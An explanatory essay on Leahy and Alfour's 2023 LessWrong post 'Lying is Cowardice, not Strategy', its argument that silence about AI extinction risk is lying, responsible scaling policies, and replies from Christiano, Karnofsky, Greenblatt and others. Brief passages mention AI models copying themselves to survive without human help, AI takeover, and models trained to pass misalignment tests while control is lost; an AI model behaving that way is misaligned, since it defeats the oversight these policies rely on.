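# "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy": Leahy and Alfour's 2023 case for candor about AI risk, and the replies

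## What the post argued and the dispute it entered

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* is a short essay about honesty among people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the London AI company Conjecture, posted it on 24 October 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public. They charged that many of their colleagues privately thought work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) should stop, but publicly backed milder measures to keep their influence with companies and governments, and they called this lying. Paul Christiano, the researcher they criticised most sharply, replied in the comments, and dozens of others joined in.

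### The authors and the year 2023

Leahy came to the subject by building AI. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source research group that reproduced the kind of language model OpenAI was then keeping private. In 2022 he started Conjecture with Alfour and Sid Black, another EleutherAI founder. Conjecture described its purpose as alignment research, or work on making AI systems do what people intend. The founders ran it as a for-profit company with products because they thought this would let them raise money quickly, and their investors included Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Leahy and Alfour were therefore running a small AI company themselves when they wrote the post. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI.

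Two open letters had shaped the debate by the time Leahy and Alfour wrote. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Leahy. The request was narrower than its reputation suggested. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it covered only the largest training runs, and that other AI research and products already on sale could continue. The organisers also guessed that the leading labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going. No pause followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had argued from the start that six months was far too little and that the halt should be indefinite.

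The second letter was a single sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading scientists and heads of AI labs declared on 30 May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. One stated aim of the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* was to make it common knowledge that serious people worry about the risk, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else knows it.

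The heads of the three best-known labs had publicly acknowledged that AI might kill everyone, but they had not agreed that anyone should stop building it, and the statement doesn't address that question. Leahy and Alfour's complaint is about this gap. They published it about a week before the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit, which Leahy attended. Ministers were then trying to find out what the AI safety community wanted.

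### Responsible scaling policies

One answer was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer's published commitment to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to hold back if its protective measures fall short. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023. A week later, ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* presented a general version of the idea. ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was then part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and now operates independently as METR.

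The developer first writes down which test results would mean that a model is too dangerous for the safeguards in place, then runs those tests as its models grow. If a model crosses a limit and the developer cannot strengthen its safeguards quickly, it pauses further scaling until it can. ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to verify that the developer was keeping these commitments. Its main example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user could extract such help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. It could not deploy the model, even to its own staff, without the first safeguard, or develop further models with the same abilities without the second.

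Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that were steps toward copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so before training any level 3 model. It also committed to pause scaling, which included improving algorithms as well as adding computing power, whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to comply with the policy. When it described the policy to the British government, Anthropic called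 this commitment perhaps the most notable part.

People who wanted a pause still saw RSPs as a rival, mostly because the default was different. An RSP lets development continue until a test finds danger, whereas the kind of moratorium Yudkowsky had in mind would stop development until someone could show that it was safe to resume. An RSP also binds only the company that adopts it, and when Anthropic announced its own, it assured customers that nothing would change in how they used Claude.

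The scheme also depends heavily on the tests. In the comments under the ARC Evals proposal, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected that developers would pick some measures of misalignment, train models to do well on them, scale up, and lose control anyway. Another commenter objected that evaluations can show that a model is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe without fundamental breakthroughs. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* predicts that the framework would do harm by default and recommends starting from the risk management that other industries already use.

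ARC Evals's wording also galled people who seek moratoriums. It had presented RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between them and people who think it too early to worry, which put them at one end of a spectrum and a respected safety organisation in the sensible centre. On 26 October, two days after Leahy and Alfour's post, the team edited the page. The revised text, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), labels the same paragraph "Broad appeal" and presents RSPs as something both camps could support. The team also added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. In a footnote, it credits unnamed readers who had worried that it would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate one, "if it could be achieved globally and reliably". The timing makes it plausible that Leahy and Alfour influenced the edit,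 but other people had complained about the phrase too.

### The argument of the post

Leahy and Alfour begin with conversations. They had discussed pauses and moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors, business peers and politicians, and they report that too many of these people reasoned in the same four steps:

1. It would be great if AGI progress stopped, but that will not happen.
2. So it makes sense to argue for something achievable, even if it is second best.
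3. The Overton window, the range of positions one can state in public without seeming extreme, is narrow. Anyone who steps outside it loses credibility on the achievable things as well.
4. It is therefore best to be tactical about what one says, while avoiding outright falsehoods.

Leahy and Alfour argue that people who hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false are lying, whatever their intention and however it feels to them. They also call this terrible strategy. Many readers rejected their definition of lying.

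The strategic complaint is that each person who keeps quiet makes an opinion look rarer than it is, so whoever voices it looks like a crank and suffers more for speaking up. Leahy and Alfour say this had happened to them. Contacts repeatedly told them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping. By that community they chiefly mean the circle around Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder. They accuse this circle of "defecting", a game theory term for serving oneself at the expense of a common effort. They also reverse the third step of the tactful reasoning, arguing that the people who feel trapped in the Overton window are the ones who set its limits.

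Leahy and Alfour write that "in a saner world, all AGI progress should have already stopped," and that otherwise there is a more than 10% chance that everyone dies. They say many in the community believe this but have not said so publicly.

This position combines a probability, which people in the field call their "p(doom)", with a judgement about what a wiser civilisation would have done. Somebody could put the danger well above 10% and still doubt that a halt is the best remedy. Even a person who accepts both beliefs could oppose a pause in the world as it is, because "in a saner world" leaves open what to do in this one. The scope of the halt is also unclear. "All AGI progress" covers more than the six-month halt to large training runs that the open letter requested, but Leahy and Alfour do not specify whether they would also stop computer chip production, or whether one country should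 stop if others carry on.

Leahy and Alfour criticize several people and organizations by name. They say Amodei used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that ARC Evals did something similar by talking of a middle ground. They write that the "loudest silence" came from Christiano, whose RSPs others were using to "safety-wash" scaling, that is, to make risky development look acceptable by describing it in the language of safety. They find it telling that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have ties to the AI safety community. They also criticize, without naming anyone, heads of AGI companies who say privately that progress should stop but fear that saying so publicly would hurt them in the race, and safety researchers who stay quiet to keep good relations with the labs. They consider the clearest exceptions to be Yudkowsky and Nate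 Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had publicly demanded a stop.

The post gives little evidence for these claims. It names no one who spoke privately, and its case against Christiano rests on what he had not said. He published his views on pauses and RSPs at almost the same time. Leahy and Alfour anticipate the objection, saying it is very easy to prove them wrong because anyone who holds the belief can write it down. That works for people who hold it, but someone who never did has nothing to confess, and to an outsider their honest disagreement can look exactly like concealment. A commenter on the copy posted to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, raised this concern.

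In the second part of the post, "Lying for Personal Gain", Leahy and Alfour respond to colleagues who had defended themselves by saying that they never stated anything they disbelieved, and that they had to watch their words because they were playing an inside game, seeking change through access and trust. The response offers what amounts to a second definition of lying. You are lying for personal gain if the main purpose of your statement is to make people think you believe something you don't, and you make it to gain influence. The first definition ignored intentions, but this one depends entirely on purpose, which makes the accusation more serious.

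From this they draw the norm "DO NOT LIE PUBLICLY ABOUT GRAVE MATTERS". They treat it as a very strong baseline and allow exceptions only if someone has a better reason than hoping to do good with the influence gained, and accepts the blame when found out. They also say people should publicly state their true beliefs about grave matters, and should press acquaintances who privately favour a stop to say so without equivocation. This duty to speak up follows from a ban on lying only if withholding a belief counts as a lie, so the argument depends heavily on their initial definition.

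In the last part, Leahy and Alfour concede that honesty makes opponents and reduces influence. They argue that people should be honest even if, as far as they can tell, it raises the chance of doom. Their reasons are largely about consequences. They say that lies harm potential allies and make lying normal, and that the conduct of leaders, funders and senior employees spreads to everyone below them. They add that candor also makes allies, now that academics and chief executives discuss extinction openly. They finish by outlining coordinated public honesty, which they think would delay AGI by much longer than any scaling policy could.

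### Three claims in one accusation

The moral claim is that selective silence about a grave danger is a form of lying, and wrong. It concerns concepts and duties, so no fact about Christiano or Amodei could settle it. The factual claim is that many people in AI safety, including some prominent ones, believed in October 2023 that AGI progress should already have stopped, and kept this from the public. What those people wrote and said before and after that date is direct evidence for or against it. The strategic claim is a political forecast that openly advocating a stop would achieve more than tact and access.

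The charge of lying depends on both of the first two claims. If withholding is dishonest but nobody was withholding anything, the people Leahy and Alfour accused merely disagreed with them. The third claim doesn't depend on the other two, since it might be wise to speak bluntly even if tact were honest. It could also be false when they are true, because someone might owe the public the truth and lose influence by telling it.

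### Reception

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score, which gives more weight to established users' votes, is called karma. In a copy of the page from 31 May 2026, "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" had 30 karma and 73 comments. It had a score of −21 on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical researchers that keeps its own count. Critical comments scored much higher. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the post misleading and needlessly adversarial in a comment that scored 103, and his follow-up with examples scored 135. Christiano's reply scored 133. On the EA Forum, the version by Leahy and Gabe had a score of −5 and 15 comments in a copy from 15 January 2025.

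The post's net score of 30, with 73 comments, suggests that readers were divided more than uninterested, and several critics conceded a good deal. Greenblatt agreed that organisations, especially AI labs, should state their views on the risk clearly. Eli Tyre, whose comment scored 50, accepted almost all of the content but disputed the framing. Eric Neyman, who worked at Christiano's organisation, thought the post broke a basic rule of civil discussion by alleging bad faith without strong evidence. He also pressed Leahy and Alfour to disclose any link to Control AI, which was then campaigning against RSPs. On the EA Forum, one reader who did not share their position explained at length why Leahy and Alfour might distrust a scaling policy from Anthropic, which had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon.

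The votes are poor evidence of whether the accusation was true, because many of the voters belonged to the accused community. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour wrote that he was happy to see people discussing norms of public honesty, but disappointed by readers who had answered that a lie of omission is not a lie.

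## Whether withholding a belief counts as lying

Leahy and Alfour count hiding a belief as lying if it predictably misleads people, which is a much wider definition than the usual philosophical one. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon reports that no definition is universally accepted. Under the traditional definition, you lie when you tell another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it.

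Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Don Fallis notes in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that several have dropped this requirement. A guilty witness facing overwhelming evidence may say "I did not do it" without expecting anyone to believe him, yet he seems to be lying. But these philosophers still require a liar to say something he believes is false.

Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying requires neither a statement nor an intention to deceive. On the traditional account, "lies of omission" are not lies unless people have agreed beforehand that silence will stand for an answer. Some writers count withholding information as lying, but usually only when someone does it to deceive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the closest match to the post's definition is Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's definition of deception, under which you deceive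 someone if you cause or allow them to hold a false belief, even by accident. Many others reject that as too broad, reserving "deceive" for deliberate acts and calling the accidental kind misleading. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* sets out Ellin's view that deliberately withholding information is deception when it leads someone to a false conclusion, but that a lie is always a statement.

In this vocabulary, the people in the post were misleading their audience, and deceiving it if they meant to. They can still be blamed for that. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Mary has not lied, but John has good reason to be angry.

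A rule against false statements may even encourage people to mislead with true ones. Zack M. Davis argues this in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful...* (2019), a reply to Yudkowsky, who had recommended asking whether each sentence is literally true. Davis expects that if a rule forbids only lying, people with strong reasons to deceive will drift toward whatever deception it still allows. He borrows a scene from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and imagines a government scientist whose boss wants a damaging report on a new alloy that has passed every test. The scientist writes that a fissure may appear after heavy use and that an unknown reaction cannot be entirely discounted. He checks that each sentence is true, but together they make a good metal seem unsafe.

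The colleagues who told Leahy and Alfour that they had never said anything they believed to be false were relying on the scientist's test. Davis gives good reasons to think that defence is inadequate. He also accepts that the scientist did not lie under the literal rule, and admits that he has no better theory of honesty.

### Alfour's wider definition

In his follow-up, Alfour defines lying as communicating "anti-information", meaning information that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He says people can lie by accident, just as they can insult someone by accident, and that they can also lie with good reason. He would allow lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for your friend, sees no harm in bluffing in games, and thinks it is acceptable for famous people to lie to keep their sexuality private.

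Alfour uses "liar" to mean someone with a predictable pattern of lying, usually about a particular subject. He doesn't treat it as a permanent trait, and says that some people lie only while they work for a certain company. He also counts many falsehoods that aren't conscious deceit. For example, he once worked with someone who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and each time promised that the next one was definite. Alfour calls the fifth promise a lie because a little reflection would have prevented it, though he admits that this usage is not standard.

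Alfour's argument extends even to people who are honest to the best of their ability. A newcomer with many concerns, most of them naive and a few serious, joins a group. Dealing properly with the serious ones would force the group to change, so its members improvise replies and, over the years, build up a stock of the ones that work. The newcomer hears a reasonable answer to every worry, is sincerely persuaded, and starts giving the same answers to others. Alfour says this person is now spreading the group's lies. He concedes that the same thing happens in every group.

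This is a believable account of groupthink, but it leaves the accused with no defence, because even someone who sincerely thinks scaling policies are the better course could be lying. By the same reasoning, Conjecture's employees could be lying whenever they repeated their founders' arguments.

One reader pointed out that it is also unclear who is supposed to do the predicting. Someone who lies by accident did not foresee the error, and listeners who foresaw it would have discounted what they heard. A neutral observer could judge only by already knowing the truth about AI risk, which the parties disagree about.

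### What an honest person may leave out

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan objected that the post's rule would require honest people to recite endless trivia. If he takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't mention it in a short conversation, the other person will predictably assume that he takes none. Filan wanted to temper the rule with the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied how speakers convey more than their words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates this with the sentence "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The sentence means only that no court has convicted him so far, but most listeners will infer that the speaker thinks one might.

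Listeners draw such conclusions because they assume a cooperative speaker will tell them what is relevant. Nobody expects to hear about iron supplements, so silence about them conveys nothing. But if an expert advising a government on AI never mentions extinction, the officials may well conclude that the expert isn't worried about it. Filan's objection therefore shows that the post's definition is too broad, but withholding a belief still misleads people when they had reason to expect to hear it.

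Eli Tyre had recently talked with a number of people in AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, and his impression was that many of them said true things but left out others that would sound too extreme. For example, they might argue for regulating advanced AI because it could help someone build a biological weapon. Tyre believed they were sincere about that danger, but an official could easily come away thinking it was their main concern. In his view, this became lying when someone was asked directly how likely an AI takeover is and implied a lower risk than they privately believed. He guessed that many of these people would do that, but said he had no specific evidence.

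The most popular comment on the EA Forum version of the essay defended second-best proposals. Its writer, whom others addressed as Daniel, said that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more achievable. He argued that this is not remotely dishonest unless they misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere.

He is right that advocating a second-best policy is not dishonest, and the first two steps of the reasoning that Leahy and Alfour attack involve only that. The best reply is that his exception matters more than he allows. People who campaign for $15 do not usually suggest that only extremists would demand $20. The post's complaint was that support for RSPs had persuaded people that there is an acceptable way to keep scaling and so nobody needs to stop. Anyone who encourages that impression while privately preferring a stop is misleading people.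 They could instead say that they would prefer a stop but think an RSP is the most they can get.

Wording can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought ARC Evals's phrase about a pragmatic middle ground loosely suggested, without arguing for it, that a pause was not a sensible goal. Greenblatt had defended the phrase but later partly agreed, saying that ARC Evals should have noted that the conclusion wasn't entirely obvious. He still didn't think this was a huge error.

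### Personal gain and bad faith

Collman agreed with most of the post and could mostly accept the word "lying", because he thought people have a duty to speak out when it is unusually important. He called the section on "lying for personal gain" silly. He argued that few people would describe seeking influence to bring about a wonderful future for everyone as personal gain, and that by the post's logic every practical step toward an altruistic goal would qualify.

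A commenter called Vaniver answered that the phrase "for personal gain" was fair, because if Alice lies to gain influence and later uses it for good, she is still promoting her own idea of the good. Collman replied that people who hear the phrase don't picture someone doing their best for the world. By the post's own standard, then, the phrase is a lie, because it predictably leads people to believe something false.

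Alfour said he could have been clearer. He distinguished actions that benefit everyone, such as raising standards of reasoning, from actions that benefit the person who takes them, such as making money. He called the second kind personal gain, whatever the person's final goal. Collman was not persuaded, and said that if the first step on the path most likely to save the world happened to earn him a million dollars, it would not follow that he took it for the money.

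Collman's argument is stronger, because the word "for" describes a motive, and Leahy and Alfour offer little evidence about anyone's motives. A weaker version of the complaint still holds. Another commenter, simeon_c, suggested that people should be especially confident before doing something that is normally wrong but benefits them. Collman agreed, but warned that the rule would help only if people noticed they were doing something wrong.

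Eric Neyman opposed alleging bad faith without strong evidence. He argued that once you treat someone's words as calculated moves in a personal agenda, you can no longer take them at face value, and the two of you can't work out the truth together. He also thought the post used "lying" to make a lesser fault sound like a worse one.

*Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, another LessWrong essay, offers the best reply. It argues that anyone can observe how a person communicates in public, and that if the pattern keeps distorting the discussion, others must be free to say so without first proving what the person was thinking. That is reasonable when the complaint is that someone's statements mislead people about the world. The complaint against Christiano, however, was that he concealed a belief, which nobody can establish from his public statements alone. Leahy and Alfour may have heard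 more in private, but given what they published, Neyman's criticism holds.

### A witness before the Senate

The commenters tested these ideas on a Senate hearing from March 2023. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government, testified before the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee with two other witnesses. All three swore to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Habryka recalled that a senator had asked Matheny directly how concerned people should be about catastrophic risks from AI, and that Matheny had answered "I don't know". By Tyre's standard this seemed to be a lie. Habryka did not fully accept that standard, and raised the case partly to look for flaws in it.

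Arthur Conmy, an AI safety researcher, watched the video and thought Habryka was being uncharitable. He thought the senator had asked how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive, and Matheny had expressed uncertainty about that. Ben Pace, who works with Habryka on LessWrong, replied that the senator had asked both whether there were apocalyptic risks and when to worry about them. He said the first two witnesses had largely dismissed the possibility and Matheny had then avoided the subject. Pace called this hiding, which he did not consider the same as lying. Conmy mostly agreed, saying Matheny seemed to have intentionally not discussed the risk, but he still doubted that anyone had asked about it directly.

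The official transcript partly supports each of them. The chairman, Gary Peters, mentioned "apocalyptic, scary stories" and then asked what risks AGI posed, how likely it was in the near future, and how fast things were moving. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, left the question of likelihood to her more technical colleagues and talked about present harms. Peters then told the next witness, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, that he was asking about "the probability of even more powerful systems", which fits Conmy's reading. Venkatasubramanian answered that AGI did not keep him up at night, because its harms would be the ones people already face. This gave Matheny an obvious chance to disagree, as Pace said.

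Matheny did not take it. He said "I do not know" and called the question really hard. He then recommended measures he thought important whether AGI was near or far off, including safety standards with outside audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. Earlier in the hearing, he had warned that AI could help design advanced biological weapons and said the country was unprepared for this threat.

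On the traditional definition, Matheny lied in saying he didn't know only if he believed he did know. Someone can think a catastrophe quite likely and still truthfully say they don't know its probability or its date. On the post's definition, he lied if he was seriously worried about AGI itself and his answer predictably left the senators thinking he wasn't. Both verdicts depend on his private beliefs, which the transcript does not reveal, and Tyre was only guessing that Matheny took the extinction arguments seriously. The evidence shows that he left part of a question unanswered, and since he had sworn to tell the whole truth, he arguably owed the committee more.

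A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post described a case with better evidence. At another Senate hearing that May, Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then moved on to the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, told the senators that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. When asked again, Altman said his company and its industry might cause significant harm to the world. The commenter called this a lie of omission. If Altman still held his earlier view, he let a senator go on thinking it was milder than it was, which Chisholm and Feehan would count as deception.

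### What honesty requires without the word "lie"

Some people in the effective altruism movement have proposed a middle position that distinguishes shallow from deep honesty. Someone who is shallowly honest says nothing they know to be false, but chooses which true things to say according to the effect they want. An advocate might, for instance, test which messages make audiences most worried about AI. Listeners can trust each sentence but still have to work out what the speaker thinks. Someone who is deeply honest explains what they believe and lets others decide how to respond, so a deeply honest advocate might explain whatever worries them personally about AI.

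Leahy and Alfour want something like deep honesty from everyone who speaks publicly about grave matters, which is more than its proponents ask for. The proponents recommend practising deep honesty more often, but think that doing so all the time would be a mistake and probably impossible. Deep honesty does not require telling everyone everything, and it allows withholding information from people who would use it to do harm. Even then, its proponents advise being open about the withholding, for example by warning listeners that you are arguing for one side or avoiding a subject.

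Even if withholding a belief isn't called lying, people have a duty not to mislead others about their views on a danger this large, whether through careful wording or through silence when others expect them to speak. When asked directly, they should answer truthfully or say that they are declining to answer. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who consistently refuses to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons. Someone at an AI company could likewise refuse to discuss pausing AI development in public. They would have to refuse every time, because if they answered only sometimes, a refusal would reveal their view.

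A duty to volunteer one's view is harder to establish. It is strongest for people who advise governments or the public on AI policy, when the belief they omit would change the decision, and stronger still if they are under oath. A junior researcher whom nobody has asked has much less of a duty to speak up. Leahy and Alfour demand more broadly that everyone who privately favours a stop should say so. That demand needs the further argument that each person's silence makes the belief look rarer than it is.

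## What the people accused of silence believed and said

The accusation depends on what particular people believed in October 2023, because nobody can conceal a belief they don't hold. They might have thought the risk was high, thought a global pause would be ideal, or wanted to campaign for one immediately. Leahy and Alfour's sentence about a saner world covers only the first two views.

### Paul Christiano

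Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) appeared on the same day as the accusation but was not a reply to it. He said in the comments under Leahy and Alfour's post that he had written it the week before because several people had asked for his views.

He thought AI developers were unprepared for very powerful systems because they lacked the science to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk, and the security even to train it safely. He wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately" until people were better prepared. He meant a global, long-lasting and well-enforced pause that would also stop the development and production of some kinds of computing hardware. He expected it to have significant drawbacks, and thought it unlikely to happen without much clearer evidence of serious risk.

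He was less sure about a pause that covered only large training runs in the West, and called its effect on global catastrophic risk ambiguous. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could catch up quickly afterwards, and some of the work might move to countries with laxer rules. He also thought the current risk was low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan to detect and respond to rising risk. But he wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often cause temporary pauses, such as requiring better security before anyone trained a larger model.

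Christiano estimated that a very good responsible scaling policy (RSP), implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold, because he expected warning signs before a catastrophe. One commenter called this figure wild and doubted that a pause of a few years could achieve so much if making AI safe turned out to be very hard. Christiano answered that a very good RSP would require a much longer pause in that case, and that he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI. His estimate therefore applies to something far more demanding than the voluntary policy Anthropic had just published. He also thought people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible", and that the policies might need another name.

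Christiano said he had never hidden his views about the dangers of AI or the advantages of going slower. A video that campaigners were showing around London that month supports him on the dangers, since in it he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. As for going slower, he said he often pointed out that risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later, usually adding that this seemed costly and politically hard. There is less evidence for this claim beyond his own word, but Leahy and Alfour offered none against it.

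Christiano's position also differs from Leahy and Alfour's. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked in the comments how they would feel about the wording "In an ideal world, we'd stop all AI progress". A reader answered that "ideal" makes a stop sound unachievable, so nobody is at fault for not stopping, whereas "saner" implies that what people are doing now is wrong. Christiano called continued development defensible under certain conditions. He openly disagreed with Leahy and Alfour about the present, and agreed with them only about what should happen in a world that cooperates.

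A commenter who had helped write the testing methods for Anthropic's RSP agreed with nearly all of Christiano's post, but added that carrying on was not sensible for the world as a whole, even if a single company could defend doing so. The commenter would not have scaled up current systems if given the power to decide for everyone.

### Holden Karnofsky and Evan Hubinger

Holden Karnofsky comes closest to the kind of person Leahy and Alfour described. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, the funder at the centre of the circle they accused, and had spent much of the previous few months helping to get RSPs adopted. On 27 October 2023, three days after their post, he published his own position on a pause. He said several people had told him it would help if he stated publicly whether he favoured one, but he did not name Leahy and Alfour among them. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's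 president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, between 10% and 90% if developers soon built sufficiently advanced AI on something like the current path. If it were all up to him, he wrote, "the world would pause now". Everyone would stop making AI more capable in general, building more of the chips most useful for large training runs, and looking for algorithms that would contribute significantly to general capability. The pause would last until it was clear how to go further with negligible catastrophic risk. He found it plausible that the world should spend decades pausing, or making small advances with pauses between them.

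This is almost exactly the belief that Leahy and Alfour said people were hiding, and Karnofsky had apparently not spelled it out before. But he didn't campaign on it because he feared that advocates would win only part of what he wanted. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban on large training runs might leave chips and algorithms improving, making progress after the ban faster than if nobody had paused. If the rules were full of loopholes, the people most worried about risk might leave AI development to those who worried less.

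He thought an American law against training runs beyond the current state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without limits on hardware or signs of international enforcement. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if enforcement was patchy and the next party in power was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement and had not decided whether he should advocate any particular policy.

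Karnofsky also agreed with Leahy and Alfour that his silence could mislead, because people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported. Leahy and Alfour were right about what one important backer of RSPs believed, but this doesn't show that he kept quiet for personal gain.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered in the comments. He wrote that if he had a magic button that would stop all AGI progress for 50 years, he "would absolutely press that button", but he did not think it was very important to make everyone say so publicly. Earlier that month, in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he had called pause advocacy "great" but complained that it lacked a coherent policy. He argued that good RSPs were a necessary first step.

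Hubinger wanted people to be clear about the risk, and thought they mostly had been. He objected to pressing them to endorse a pause. He argued that climate scientists helped their cause by warning publicly that climate change was dangerous. But he thought it did harm to pressure them to say that shrinking the economy would solve the problem, even though a button that halved consumption probably would solve it. In a comment under Christiano's post, he called this kind of pressure purity-testing.

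A commenter there replied that saying a pause would solve the problem is not the same as endorsing it as a policy, since one can also say that another measure is more likely to succeed in practice. When someone objected that the public would miss the nuance, the commenter proposed putting it in every RSP and every detailed proposal for regulation, so that everyone with significant influence on policy would know what the field considered ideal.

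This is a better answer to Hubinger than the accusation of lying. An official who reads policy proposals can understand the difference between an ideal and a recommendation. Christiano and Karnofsky each explained it in a few paragraphs, but in forum posts, which officials were much less likely to read than the RSPs themselves.

### Ryan Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt, who said he was friendly with many of the people accused and often talked to them, argued that the post had misstated their beliefs. Among other things, he said it conflated a scaling pause, which stops only the largest training runs, with a full pause, which also stops progress in hardware and algorithms.

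Many people doubted that a scaling pause would help much because of "overhang", the rapid catch-up afterwards that Christiano and Karnofsky also feared. A full pause would avoid this, but Greenblatt thought it would mean asking chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down, which is far harder than asking AI labs to stop. He thought a major reason people didn't publicly say that a full pause would be better was that working out which pause would beat a well-implemented RSP is itself a technical problem.

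The sentence he was criticising says "all AGI progress", so Leahy and Alfour had not asked only for a scaling pause. His complaint is a fairer criticism of how they treated support for RSPs as evidence of a hidden wish to stop. Daniel Filan gave a good reply to the point about difficulty. Greenblatt had said that if he ran the United States he would mostly pursue safety standards like RSPs, because strong international coordination was lacking. Filan answered that anyone in that position could try to create that coordination, and would certainly fail if they never said what they wanted.

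Greenblatt also gave rough estimates of his own, which he said were not well considered:

| What happens | His estimate of the chance of doom |
|---|---|
| Overall, allowing for whatever people end up doing | 35% |
| A scaling pause by executive order in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulatory agency, with rules like RSPs and required safety arguments, becomes law in 2024 | 5% |
| Strong international coordination pauses all AI progress for ten years or more, starting with hardware | 3% |

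By these numbers, a global pause is the best outcome, but good regulation is nearly as safe. Greenblatt took Leahy and Alfour to mean that stopping is the only way to bring the risk below 10%. He rejected that, and said that many of the people they criticised did too. Christiano's figures fit Greenblatt's description, since a tenfold cut would reduce a 10–20% chance of takeover to 1–2% without the immediate global halt that Christiano considered ideal.

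Leahy and Alfour's sentence can also be read as a forecast, which Greenblatt's numbers support. If a global pause had a 5% chance of happening, his overall estimate of 35% would imply about a 37% chance of doom without one. Someone with these numbers could truthfully say that a global pause would be ideal and that humanity will probably face more than a 10% risk without one, while still denying that humanity has to stop to get below 10%. Joe Collman, who otherwise defended much of the post, agreed that it was unclear what "many people" were supposed to believe.

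The estimates also show why such a person might not campaign for a pause. Compared with the overall figure, good regulation lowers the risk by 30 percentage points and a global pause by 32. If you could campaign for only one, the pause would be the better choice only if it was at least 94% as likely to succeed as regulation, and few people in 2023 would have thought it was. The two campaigns might help each other, though, and Greenblatt warned that his numbers partly reflect other conditions, since a world capable of pausing all AI progress would probably be handling other things well too.

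Collman was less confident that regulation would work. He asked why anyone should expect an RSP to trigger a pause, when a lab could always argue that stopping alone wouldn't help. Greenblatt replied that he was disputing the claim about what the accused people believed, not arguing that they were right. An accusation of lying depends on what they believed, because someone can put too much faith in regulation without being dishonest.

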